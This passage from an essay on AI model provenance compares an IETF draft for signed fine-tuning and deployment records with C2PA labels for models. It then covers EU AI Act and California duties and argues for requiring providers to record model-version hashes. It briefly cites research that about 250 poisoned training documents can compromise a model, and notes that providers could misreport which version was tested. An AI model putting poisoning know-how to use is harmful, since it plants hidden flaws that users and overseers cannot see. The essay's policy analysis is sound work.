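The larger problem is that the provider signs everything with its own keys. A dishonest provider can falsely record that all the training data are licensed and that a screening found no poisoned documents. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, which would be 0.5% of a dataset with 51,800 records. Only the deployment record has a place for a hardware attestation. The signatures protect customers against outsiders who tamper with a model or an answer and make it hard for a provider to deny its claims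 later, but they don't show that the claims are true.

Each signed answer has a sequence number, which could help a regulator notice withheld results. For example, a regulator who received answers 1 to 40 and 42 to 50 could ask about number 41. The draft doesn't describe this use, and a provider could avoid detection by running a second deployment.

Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and submission doesn't imply endorsement. Sharif's draft expired on 2 October 2026, apparently without a successor. Tsyrulnikov's narrower draft from July 2026 defines a signed receipt for one answer from an attested machine. It leaves chains and GPU attestation for later.

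The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, is best known for labels that record how someone made an image. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same labels to models. The label on a fine-tuned model or a LoRA adapter lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The label on an answer can then name either the adapter alone or the adapter and the base model together as its source. Naming both is clearer, but the guidance doesn't yet explain how to describe combinations of models. Publishers can optionally add an attestation of the software and devices they used.

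| Part of the hospital's chain | Sharif's draft | C2PA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to fine-tuned model | Not recorded | Recorded as an ingredient |
| Fine-tuned to quantized model | Recorded, with the rounding error in each layer | No specific guidance |
| Safety evaluation | Not recorded | Possible through a linked model card |
| Adapter | Not recorded | Recorded, with its base model and dataset |
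| Answer | Signed, with the model's hash | Labelled, with the model as an ingredient |

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

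The hospital's job would be far below both thresholds. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so 4.5 hours of fine-tuning uses at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/2,000 of the lower threshold. The hospital might not even count as the modifier, because the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's service.

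The guidelines also define a model broadly enough to cover versions with different hashes. If a provider quantizes or further trains its own model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. In the hospital's chain, 3f9a, b07c and e51d could therefore be one model in law. A provider might report a safety test of b07c as a test of "the model" while serving e51d. The provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it throughout its life, but a regulator who wants to know which version was tested has to ask for the hash.

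Most of the duties concern documents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must describe the model's architecture, training process, data and computing resources, and give this description to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the changes and the new data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The Commission has been able to fine providers who breach the duties since 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

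Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to respect trade secrets in the information they obtain. So a provider may have to show officials information that a zero-knowledge proof would hide, and rely on their legal duty to keep it confidential.

Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ requires attestations or zero-knowledge proofs. Providers can show compliance by following an official code of practice or by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses case by case. A provider could offer a chain of attestations as part of its evidence, though the Commission might not accept it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

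A medical chatbot may also fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed those rules, to 2027 and 2028 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, notes that it did not roll back any rules already in force. The amendment also affects who would check the evidence. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office alone now oversees systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If the hospital builds its chatbot on another company's model, a national authority may have to check the evidence instead.

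Sharif lists four articles of the AI Act that the draft's records would help satisfy, but this is one author's reading. Three of them apply to high-risk systems. The fourth, Article 50, is mainly about telling people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content, which can be done without identifying the exact model.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also relies on documents. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. None of these EU or Californian rules requires a provider to prove how it fine-tuned, quantized or served a model.

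### Should regulators require such evidence?

The best argument for requiring attestation is that regulators otherwise depend on documents the provider wrote. Regulators can demand more information, but checking it takes expert staff and access to secrets that could leak. Any number of customers and authorities can check the same signed quote without seeing the weights. PAL\*M's measurements added at most 2.3% to the running time of fine-tuning. A requirement would also give providers a reason to fix the gaps in the standards, something few customers can demand on their own.

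That figure understates the burden. The protected hardware slows the work, and zero-knowledge proofs of a whole job could take months. A rule that accepted only attestations would make Intel, AMD and NVIDIA gatekeepers for the industry, and small firms with older equipment might have to move their work to a large cloud company. The hardware also isn't mature enough for such a rule, since an owner with physical access can forge its attestations.

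False assurance worries me less than cost for a careful regulator and more for everyone else.

An expert knows that "verified fine-tuning" describes a process, but a patient who sees those words on a chatbot may think its advice is safe. A hospital may also test the model less thoroughly because it has a certificate. Requiring proofs would do little about the most important training runs, because a provider that trains a dangerous model in secret won't submit evidence about it.

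On balance, a general requirement would be premature in 2026, but a narrower one would be easy to meet. Regulators could require providers to record a hash of every model version they deploy, including any adapter, tokenizer and chat template, and to state in each safety report the hash of the version they tested. Hashing an 8-billion-weight model took less than 30 seconds in the PAL\*M tests. A provider could still lie about which version it serves, but only in a specific, signed statement that later evidence could contradict. If providers also had to keep the files, auditors could apply proof methods to them as those methods improve.
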